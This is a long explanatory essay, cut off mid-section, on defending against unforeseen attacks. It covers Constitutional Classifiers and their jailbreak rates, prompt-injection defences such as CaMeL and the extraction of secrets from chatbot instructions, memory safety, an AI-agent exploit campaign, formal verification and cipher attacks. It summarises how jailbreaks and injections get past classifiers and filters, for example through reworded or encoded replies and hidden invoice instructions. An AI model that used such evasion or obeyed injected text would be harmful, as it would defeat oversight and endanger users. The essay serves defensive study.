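*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests of the original design and three replacements. In the original, one classifier saw only the prompt and the other saw only the reply, so attackers could make each look harmless by itself. The first replacement, an exchange classifier, reads the reply together with the prompt. The second adds a smaller classifier that needs less compute, screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones.

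The final version, built for real products, replaces the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. The probe calculates a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute because the model has already produced that activity. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than two ordinary classifiers do.

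In the table, a serious breach is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The computing column compares the extra computing each defence needs with what the original design needs.

| Design | Attack queries | Serious breaches | Breaches per million queries | Extra computing | Ordinary requests refused |
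|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large, and few companies would object to refusing one request in 2,000. The evidence that the final version is more robust than the others is weaker, because it rests on a single breach in about 1,700 hours of testing. At the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 breaches on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 breaches in 993,000 queries, which is less than half the original rate and stronger evidence of improvement.

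Paid volunteers may also miss attacks that experts can find. None of the volunteers found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that outside experts did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

Evading a classifier can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% under one and to 32% under the other. An attacker who gets past the defence gains little if the model then gives incorrect chemistry answers. However, Cunningham and colleagues warned that people would probably find attacks that weaken the model less.

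The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) presented an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested the method on three Claude models protected by Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The latest classifier in use failed to block 92% to 100% of harmful biology queries, and the jailbroken models lost less than 5% of their capability. Constitutional Classifiers therefore don't withstand a skilled, well-resourced attacker.

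Defences do seem to have made attacks slower. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that UK AISI had broken every leading model it tested, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. Getting help with biological weapons took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for some other harmful content. This difference fits a defence that covers only the harms its developers have listed.

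In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under the same conditions and found that the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to jailbreak.

The two stronger models have both failed outside that test. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, according to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, which it says blocks that jailbreak more than 99% of the time. That figure is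 for a known attack, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would block new ones.

### A filter that no prompt can persuade

Constitutional Classifiers are themselves language models, so a clever enough prompt or reply can mislead them. Ordinary program code can't be persuaded. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of defence on a narrow task. They hid three secrets, such as a database access code, in a chatbot's instructions and had another language model try to extract them. The attacker sent ten prompts per round, saw the replies and revised its approach for up to 500 rounds.

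The nine configurations tested ranged from no defence to every defence combined. Some defences were instructions to the chatbot to give its developer's instructions priority over the user's, or never to reveal secrets. Another screened the user's messages. An output filter, written in a few lines of code, blocked any reply containing text copied from the developer's instructions.

Five individual defences without the output filter each leaked nearly everything, between rounds 39 and 277. The two configurations with the filter had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. When the researchers removed the filter from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but never anything serious. Several individually weak defences together therefore limited the damage, though they didn't prevent leaks.

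Short tests of these defences also mislead. One defence repeated the security rules at the start and end of the chatbot's instructions. Its worst leak, on a scale from 0 to 1, scored 0.05 after 25 rounds but 0.95 after 277. For each defence that eventually broke, scores stayed near zero for a long time before it suddenly failed, much as KataGo did against the original cyclic attacker.

The output filter's perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the scoring system both search for exact copies of the secret text. If the chatbot had reworded a secret or written it in code, the filter would have let it through and the scoring system would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which probably matters in practice because disguised replies were among the most successful strategies in Anthropic's public demo. Most of the researchers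 work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends its product.

The filter blocks any exact copy of a secret, whatever attack produced it. This works only because the defender has a complete list of the secrets, and nobody could list every dangerous sentence about chemistry. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping secrets out of the chatbot's instructions, so that an attacker has no secrets to extract.

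### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes a similar approach to prompt injection. It assumes that some injections will fool the model and restricts what can happen as a result. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" design, in which one language model plans and another reads. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes how the parts fit together.

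Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the plumber's invoice in their inbox. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model sees the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the program needs information from the invoice, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which can read the email but can't use any tools.
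3. The interpreter labels the amount and account number as coming from an email.
4. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks a policy written in code. The policy might, for example, forbid payments to an account number that came from an untrusted source.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails, they aren't forwarded, because the program has no step that does this and the quarantined model can't add one. The attacker can still change the account number, which the labels and policies are meant to catch. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL handles unfamiliar injections better than text filters do because it checks where data came from, however the attack is worded.

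CaMeL has the best claim to being attack-agnostic among defences for general-purpose assistants, but it covers a limited set of harms. It assumes the user is trustworthy, so it does nothing about jailbreaks. It also cannot guarantee that what the quarantined model reads is true, so a web page's author can still mislead a user who asks for a summary of the page.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. When a secret determines whether the program changes a variable, CaMeL labels the variable as secret only if the change happens. An unchanged variable carries no such label, even though the lack of a change can reveal the secret. CaMeL also restarts failed programs from outside the part of the system that tracks labels, so the pattern of failures can leak information. CaMeL has no mathematical proof of security, and its designers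 call formalising it a "crucial direction" for further work.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language and proved that it guarantees a property called noninterference. Roughly, if two runs of a program differ only in their secret data, an observer who sees only the public results can't tell them apart, and untrusted data can't affect trusted results. Because language models are random, the theorem compares the probabilities of different results. It doesn't rule out a program revealing something by failing to finish. The theorem covers every program in the language, including those a model writes during a task, and a computer has checked the proof.

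As with certified image classifiers, the proof holds whatever attacks people try, but it covers only what the designers specified. Someone still has to label the data correctly and choose sensible policies.

Garby and colleagues also measured the drawbacks of the protection. They ran CaMeL and Randori, an agent written in their own language, on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each with nine attacks. The table combines results from two or three language models per system, and some of the CaMeL runs did not finish.

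| System | Tasks completed when not under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 67–71% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 65–75% | 2 of 1,296 |
| Randori, no exceptions allowed | 54–63% | 0 of 864 |

Turning on CaMeL's policies roughly halved the number of tasks it completed. The exact figures are uncertain because the test had only 16 tasks, but CaMeL completed only 7 of AgentDojo's 21 office-chat tasks with its policies on. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable task performance. The results may differ because the evaluations used different tasks and policies.

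The policies would matter much more against an attacker who understood CaMeL than they did in this test, where they stopped only a handful of attacks that the rest of CaMeL let through. AgentDojo uses a fixed list of attacks, and in about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack in the banking tests, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never involve. Separating the two models is generally enough to stop those. An attacker who understood CaMeL would concentrate on the remaining third, where the program already includes something useful to them, such as a payment.

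CaMeL also needs more preparation than an ordinary assistant. The privileged model writes its program before seeing any results, so it needs a description of each tool's output format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add this information to every tool's description before the agents were reasonably useful. The paper describes this as a modest task that a company needs to do only once per set of tools.

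The lost usefulness is harder to fix, because many ordinary requests involve acting on untrusted information. If someone asks an assistant to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50, the account number has to come from a web page. Randori therefore lets its planning model write exceptions into the program, before it has read anything untrusted, that allow a particular piece of outside data to go into a payment. These exceptions recovered most of the lost tasks, but they also let through the two successful attacks in the table.

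In both of those attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay the bill in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where the data came from can't distinguish a genuine bill from a false one in the same file. Garby and colleagues could block the attack by forbidding exceptions, but then the agent couldn't pay the genuine bill either. CaMeL's designers found the same case in their own tests and excluded it from their threat model.

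## Is it better to patch software flaws or to remove whole classes of them?

CaMeL uses ordinary program code to contain a language model, but that code can have exploitable flaws. Developers can patch these flaws one at a time, after somebody finds them, or use tools that rule out a whole class of them. For new code, ruling out the class is usually better because it works against attacks nobody has thought of yet. At Google, it also seems to have made development faster. But old code still needs patches, and no language or proof prevents every kind of mistake.

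### How a memory-safety flaw works

A memory-safety flaw lets an attacker make a program read or write memory that it shouldn't. Suppose a program in the language C stores each user as eight bytes for a name, followed by one byte that records whether the user is an administrator (0 for no, anything else for yes):

```
struct { char name[8]; char is_admin; } user;
user.is_admin = 0;
strcpy(user.name, input);
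```

The last line copies whatever the user typed into the space for the name, without checking its length. If someone types nine letters, the ninth goes into the administrator byte. That byte is no longer 0, so the program treats them as an administrator. In more serious attacks, the extra text overwrites the memory that determines which instruction the program runs next, and the attacker can then run their own code.

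A patch that adds a length check to this line would stop every attack on the line, including ones nobody has tried, but it would not protect the other places where a large program copies data.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin check every array access against the array's length, so a program that tries to write a ninth letter into an eight-byte array stops with an error. These languages also prevent another common flaw, in which a program uses a piece of memory after releasing it for other purposes. Java and Kotlin release memory only when nothing in the program refers to it. Rust's compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use it after its release.

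These checks apply to every input, so the developer doesn't have to guess what an attacker will send. An attacker may still be able to crash the program by triggering an error, but a crash is usually less harmful than a takeover. Rust lets developers mark sections of code as "unsafe" when they need to do something the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware directly. A mistake in one of these sections can bring the flaw back.

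### Android's switch to memory-safe languages

Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code in about 2019, when memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Google reported that the share had fallen to 24% in 2024, compared with about 70% across the industry. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Android's share fell below 20% in 2025.

The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so their share didn't shrink just because other kinds of flaw became more common. Google expected a total of 36 for 2024. It says memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe than other kinds and easier to reach remotely, so Android's overall risk has probably fallen too.

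The Android team has found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 per million lines. Vander Stoep calls this a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

The team found only one flaw in the Rust code, which is a tiny sample, and people have had less time to find flaws in that code because it is newer. But these limitations are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. If the Rust code had another 100 undiscovered flaws, its density would be about 20 per million lines, still 50 times lower than for C and C++.

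The team found the flaw in unsafe Rust code, in a library for reading image files, and fixed it before release. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, would also have made the flaw impossible to exploit. Scudo places forbidden areas of memory next to some blocks of data, so a program that writes past the end of one of these blocks crashes immediately. Not every Android phone uses Scudo, but Vander Stoep cites the case as a reason to keep other protections alongside a safe language.

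About 4% of Android's Rust code, roughly 200,000 lines, is unsafe. If it had as many memory-safety flaws per line as C and C++ code, it would contain about 200, so even unsafe Rust looks much safer than C.

Making an image classifier more robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures, but Android's developers don't seem to have faced a similar trade-off in adopting Rust. According to Vander Stoep, Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and the team undoes medium and large ones about a quarter as often. These comparisons cover changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers. But the languages weren't assigned at random, so part of the difference could come from which projects used Rust.

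### Why changing only the new code worked

The number of flaws in Android fell substantially even though the team had left most of the old code alone, and most of the code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024.

Google's explanation is that flaws are concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. If the average flaw lasts λ years, the share of flaws left after t years is:

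e^(−t/λ)

Google's simulation of a codebase like Android's uses an average flaw lifetime of 2.5 years. At that rate, new code has about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A 2022 study of open-source software by Alexopoulos and colleagues found longer lifetimes, which lower the ratio to about 3.4.

If a team adds 100 memory-safety flaws a year and the average flaw lasts 2.5 years, the program will settle at about 250 flaws, with the team fixing them as fast as it adds them. If the team then writes all its new code in a memory-safe language, about 168 of the 250 will be left after one year and 34 after five, even if nobody rewrites any old code. Google's simulation assumes a more gradual switch, spread over ten years while the codebase keeps growing, and the number of flaws still falls substantially by the end.

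This also suggests that a team with limited time should start with its new code, because rewriting a million lines of old code would take a lot of work and remove relatively few flaws.

The old flaws disappear largely because people keep finding and patching them, so the Android strategy depends on reactive defence. The safe language stops new flaws from replacing them, and without it the patches would only have kept the total steady.

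The formula counts only flaws that people eventually find. Old code may look safer than it is because nobody has examined it closely for years. AI tools are now finding flaws that testers had long missed, so the true density of flaws in old code could be higher than in Google's figures.

### Other possible causes of Android's improvement

Rust can't fully explain why memory-safety flaws became a smaller share of Android's flaws. Vander Stoep's charts show that Google's own developers added very little Rust to Android before 2023, but memory-safety flaws had already fallen below 70% of the total in 2022. Java and Kotlin are also memory-safe and probably account for some of the early fall.

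Google says the real results were better than its simulation predicted, possibly because it also worked on its old code over the same period. That work may have included fuzzing, which sends a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see which ones crash it, and features like Scudo that make flaws harder to exploit.

Nobody can say exactly how much each change contributed, because there is no comparable version of Android that kept using C++. The industry norm of about 70% is only a rough comparison, but many other companies also patch and fuzz their code, which suggests that those methods alone wouldn't have brought Android below 20%. The difference in vulnerability density between Rust and C++ also supports the view that the change of language was a major cause.

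### Patching against faster attackers

Patching works only if people install the patch before an attacker exploits the flaw. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The median for other flaws is 107 days, so organisations give surprisingly little priority to the exploited ones.

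The data come from February 2026 and cover flaws disclosed over the previous two years. Patching may have become faster since then, but attackers have also become faster.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers flaws from January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026) summarises the results in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. The number of newly disclosed flaws more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

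Some of these were zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. Google counted an average of 11 a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025. These averages imply that about 88 of the 141 flaws were zero-days. Installing every patch immediately would not have protected owners against the first attacks on them.

The number of already public flaws that attackers exploited grew faster, from about 31 in all of 2025 to about 53 in the first eight months of 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements because this is easier than discovering a new flaw.

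A campaign against PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing, shows how this works. PaperCut published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks on the internet, traced what one attacker did four days later:

1. At 14:44 the attacker downloaded the advisory and copies of the software from before and after the patch.
2. AI agents compared the two versions to see what had changed, and built an exploit for the flaw.
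3. The attacker set up a private network with a vulnerable PaperCut server for practice, while other agents compiled a list of targets.
4. At 18:39 the attacker broke into a real server in Australia.
5. The next morning, hundreds of agents began attacking the other targets, and broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

The attacker eventually got into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations. If owners patch at a steady rate and the median time to patch is 87 days, about 97% of vulnerable systems are still unpatched after four days. PaperCut's customers may have been quicker, but many did not patch in time.

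Hints about a flaw can also leak before a patch is ready. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, posted a fix for a web library so that other developers could discuss it. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving probes for the same kind of flaw (Willison, 2026). Madhavapeddy says his own AI agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*).

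Defenders can still prioritise. Markovic reports that Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. An organisation that could predict which flaws attackers would choose could patch those first and leave most of the rest for later, but it might have only a few days to decide.

General precautions also limited the damage from the PaperCut attacks. A web firewall blocked at least one of them, and GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control of the network at only 12 organisations, although the attacker hadn't tried to go further at some of the others. One method of gaining full control relied on flaws from 2021 that some victims still hadn't patched.

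### Which attacks memory safety would have stopped

A memory-safe language probably wouldn't have prevented either case. PaperCut is written in Java, which is memory-safe. Madhavapeddy's library is written in OCaml, which is also memory-safe in normal use, and tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, identifies its flaw as path traversal. In this kind of attack, someone requests a file whose name includes "../", which means "go up one folder", to reach private files outside a web server's public folder. The server opens the file because it doesn't check the name properly, and it never accesses memory it shouldn't.

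Markovic describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that a memory-safe program could also have. The software could pass text from an outsider to the operating system as a command. An AI research agent found the flaw, and attackers were exploiting it within four days of its disclosure.

Developers can sometimes remove whole classes of flaws like these too. For example, a web library could provide only one function for opening files, which always rejects names that lead outside the public folder. Google says this approach has worked against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in other people's browsers.

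People have to recognise a class of flaws before they can remove it. Programmers had to see many memory-safety flaws before they understood them well enough to design languages that prevent them. Removing a class is therefore partly a reaction to past attacks, though it also protects against future attacks of the same kind.

### Proving that code is safe

Formal verification can cover more kinds of mistakes than a safe language can. Developers write a precise specification of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms every step of the proof.

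The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the memory and hardware. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of an essay by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, reports that verifying seL4 took 20 person-years. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for each of the 8,700 lines of C code.

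The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 and other verified software in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). The programme began with a small drone running ordinary software. A team of professional hackers got in through the camera, overwrote the encryption keys that protected the drone's radio link, and flew it back to their own base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

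A second team then rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of the drone's software, according to DARPA (2025). Their method combined programming languages that rule out certain flaws with a verified microkernel that keeps the parts of the system separate (Cofer, 2018). The researchers later did the same for Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

According to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the seL4 microkernel divided the main computer into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, including the code for communicating with the ground and with the flight controls. The other held the camera software, which ran on ordinary, unverified Linux. If hackers took over the camera again, seL4 was supposed to keep them in that partition.

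The hackers first failed to get into the helicopter. DARPA then gave them access to the camera partition, and they couldn't get out of it or disrupt anything else. They failed again while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a flight in February 2017 in which the helicopter completed its mission under attack without the safety pilot touching the controls.

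This is a good test of robustness to an unknown attack, because the designers assumed the camera would fail and didn't need to know how. DARPA also says nobody has successfully hacked the system since, but this is weaker evidence because few people have had the chance to attack a military helicopter.

### AI-written proofs

Few projects can spend 20 person-years on a proof, but with AI, proofs take much less work. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to this work because their mistakes do little harm. The checker rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again.

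In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem and used its own AI model, Claude, to write the proofs. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes widely used software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

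Each library already had fuzz tests, which run it on varied inputs to look for crashes. The researchers turned these tests into statements about every input below a size limit. Claude then tried to prove that the compiled program would always finish normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. Such a proof covers every input below the limit, whereas fuzzing can try only a small fraction of them and may miss the one that an attacker finds.

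The proofs run to about 180 million lines, some 900 times as long as seL4's. Length is a poor guide to quality, since AI-written proofs may be wordy, but nobody could have written that many lines by hand. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its memory.

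### What the proofs leave out

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only inputs under 64 MB at 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests feed data into the libraries. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip. Most phones and laptops use other chips, so they run different compiled code. A program can also call a library in ways that the tests never do.

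A program proven never to crash can still do the wrong thing. For example, a web server could return a private file through path traversal without crashing. Ruling that out requires someone to think of a different specification, such as "never return a file from outside the public folder".

Some proofs cover what a program should do as well as how it might crash. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, matches its published specification. Compression is an unusually easy case because a precise specification already existed. Few programs have one, and if the specification contains a mistake, a program can be proved to match it and still have a flaw.

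The HACMS proofs have a similar gap. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) explains that the verified autopilot accepts only authenticated, correctly formed commands. But an attacker who gained control of the ground station could presumably send harmful commands that pass both checks. Proofs about software also generally assume that the hardware behaves as specified.

An attacker therefore has to look for attacks that the specification doesn't cover, as with certified image classifiers. But software developers are in a better position, because memory safety covers most of the serious flaws that C and C++ programs have had.

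### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders have the same AI tools as attackers and can use them before releasing a program. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used AI to find and fix 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in one month of 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined.

Galois, which works on formal verification, nevertheless thinks defenders will lose this race, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw and a defender has to find them all. That is true, but repeated searching can still make it much harder for an attacker to find one. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each run of an AI tool has a 50% chance of finding each flaw. If the defender runs the tool four times and fixes everything it finds, about six flaws will be left. An attacker who then runs the same tool once has a 96% chance of finding at least one. If the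 defender runs the tool ten times first, the attacker's chance falls to about 5%.

The example favours the defender because it treats the runs as independent. In practice, a tool tends to miss the same difficult flaws each time, and an attacker with a better tool may find them. New code also brings new flaws, so the defender has to keep searching. But a program with a fixed set of flaws gets safer each time someone repairs one properly, unlike the Go programs, which kept losing to slightly different rings.

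Searching for flaws can also catch those that a safe language allows. In 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google found the exploit first, which may have prevented this. According to The Next Web, the flaw was a logic error in code that looked correct to traditional scanning tools.

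How much it helps to find a flaw before attackers do depends on how quickly the fix reaches users. Mozilla can send an update to most copies of Firefox within days. PaperCut's customers run the software on their own servers and have to install the patch themselves. Because publishing a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, finding a flaw first in software like this can make things worse for anyone who doesn't update.

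Patching also takes people's time. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone. The project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something worth looking into. A company can hire more staff to handle such reports, but many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers.

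In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google Cloud's security products, expects software to be harder to exploit than ever once developers routinely use AI, but warns that until then attackers will use the same tools on software that nobody has hardened. This was already happening by November 2026. In *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, Markovic (2026) reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant had found an attack framework that exploited patched flaws without any human input.

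Old code may need less patching as proofs become easier to produce. The 123 libraries were existing software, and Claude verified them without anyone rewriting them in Rust. Each proof applies to one version of the code, so developers would have to update the proof whenever they changed the program, but AI could do much of that work too. Old programs that nobody maintains would still be a problem, because someone would have to install the verified version.

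## Can a cipher resist attacks that nobody has published?

Some ciphers have withstood attacks that became public years after their design, while others have failed completely. Cryptographers can't list every way to attack a cipher, so they try to show that it withstands every attacker with computing power below a stated limit.

### A definition that covers every method

A standard definition of security describes a game. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker knows everything about the cipher except the key.

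1. The defender picks a key at random.
2. The attacker may obtain encryptions of as many messages as they like.
3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. The defender tosses a coin and encrypts one of them.
4. The attacker guesses which one it was.

A blind guess is right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is:

ε = Pr[correct guess] − 1/2

The cipher is secure for the limits t and ε if no algorithm that takes at most t steps has an advantage above ε. The definition covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

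The limit on steps is necessary because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. A machine that tests a trillion keys per second would take 20 hours to try all 2^56 keys of DES, a cipher from the 1970s. Trying every 128-bit key would take the same machine about 10 billion billion years.

### Reducing a cipher to a hard problem

Nobody can test a cipher against every possible attack algorithm, so cryptographers use reductions. A reduction is a proof that anyone who could break the cipher could also solve a mathematical problem that people believe is hard.

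ElGamal encryption has a short security proof. The scheme uses arithmetic in a finite system where computing g^a from a is easy, but recovering a from g^a is apparently hard. Alice keeps the number a secret and publishes g^a. To send her a message m, Bob picks a random b and sends g^b along with m × g^(ab). Alice computes g^(ab) from g^b and her secret, then divides it out to recover m. The hard problem is to tell g^(ab) from a random value Z, given only g^a and g^b.

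Suppose somebody has a program that wins the game with advantage ε. They could use it on the hard problem like this:

1. Give the program g^a as the public key, and let it choose two messages.
2. Toss a coin to pick one of the messages, m, and give the program g^b and m × Z.
3. If the program guesses the message correctly, answer that Z is g^(ab). Otherwise, answer that Z is random.

When Z is g^(ab), the program receives a valid encryption and guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + ε. When Z is random, m × Z reveals nothing about m, so the program is right exactly half the time. The difference is ε, so a program that breaks ElGamal also solves the hard problem about equally well, with almost no extra computation. The proof uses only the program's answers, so it holds however the program works.

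However, nobody has published a proof that this problem, or any other problem behind today's public-key ciphers, is hard. People believe these problems are hard mainly because attempts to solve them have failed. People have been trying to factor large numbers, the problem behind the RSA cipher, for about 350 years, according to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

### DES and the attack its designers kept secret

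DES has no such reduction. A team at IBM designed it in the early 1970s, and it became a US standard in 1977. It encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of a 56-bit key and then replaces small groups of bits using lookup tables called S-boxes.

In 1990, Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, published a new way to attack ciphers of this type. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages, x and x′, that differ in chosen bits. Mixing in a key k doesn't change the difference between them:

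(x ⊕ k) ⊕ (x′ ⊕ k) = x ⊕ x′

Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters the first S-boxes without knowing the key. S-boxes turn some input differences into particular output differences unusually often, and the attacker looks for a likely chain of differences through the whole cipher.

In DES, the most useful pattern covers two rounds and holds about once in 234 tries. To cover 13 rounds, it has to hold six times in a row, which has a probability of (1/234)^6, or about 2^−47. The attacker therefore needs roughly 2^47 chosen messages.

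The first version of Biham and Shamir's attack broke eight-round DES in a few minutes on a PC, and was faster than exhaustive search against DES with up to 15 rounds. They extended it to all 16 rounds about two years later. Coppersmith, in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), puts the data needed for the 16-round attack at more than 10^15 bytes of chosen messages, far more than any real user would encrypt for an attacker.

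DES did so well against differential cryptanalysis because its designers already knew about the attack. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* reports that Coppersmith, one of the designers, told Biham and Shamir that the team had known about it in 1974. Because the attack was so powerful against other ciphers, IBM kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency.

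The Japanese company NTT published the cipher FEAL in 1987 as a faster alternative to DES. FEAL prompted Biham and Shamir to develop the first version of their attack, differential cryptanalysis. The attack breaks eight-round FEAL with about 2,000 chosen messages, compared with 140 trillion for DES. NTT had already increased FEAL's rounds from four to eight, and later recommended 32.

Differential cryptanalysis was a known attack for IBM, although nobody had published it. Small changes to DES would have made the cipher much more vulnerable to it, so its resistance came from careful tuning against this method.

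Linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui applied to DES in 1993, is a better test of DES against an unforeseen attack, because IBM's team apparently hadn't tuned the S-boxes against it. The attacker looks for combinations of message, ciphertext and key bits whose sum is an even number slightly more or less often than half the time. If the probability of an even sum differs from one half by δ, the attacker needs roughly 1/δ² messages to detect the bias and learn something about the key.

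The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* lists linear cryptanalysis as the best analytical attack on DES as of 2008. It needs 2^43 messages, one-sixteenth as many as differential cryptanalysis, and the attacker only has to know the messages, not choose them. The attack still requires about 70 terabytes of data encrypted under a single key, so DES held up fairly well in practice.

Trying keys one after another, an attack known from the start, finally made DES unusable. Critics had warned in the 1970s that its 56-bit keys were too short. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key this way in 56 hours.

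### How SIKE failed

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the elliptic-curve ciphers that protect most internet traffic. The US standards agency, NIST, has therefore been running a public competition since 2016 to find "post-quantum" replacements. One candidate, SIKE, was based on an earlier design, and between them the two had withstood every known attack for over a decade. In July 2022, NIST kept SIKE in the competition for further study. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it on an ordinary computer.

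A SIKE private key is a long path of steps from one elliptic curve to another. Both end points are public, and finding the path between them seems to be hard. But the public key also includes where the path sends certain points on the first curve, because two people need this information to compute a shared secret.

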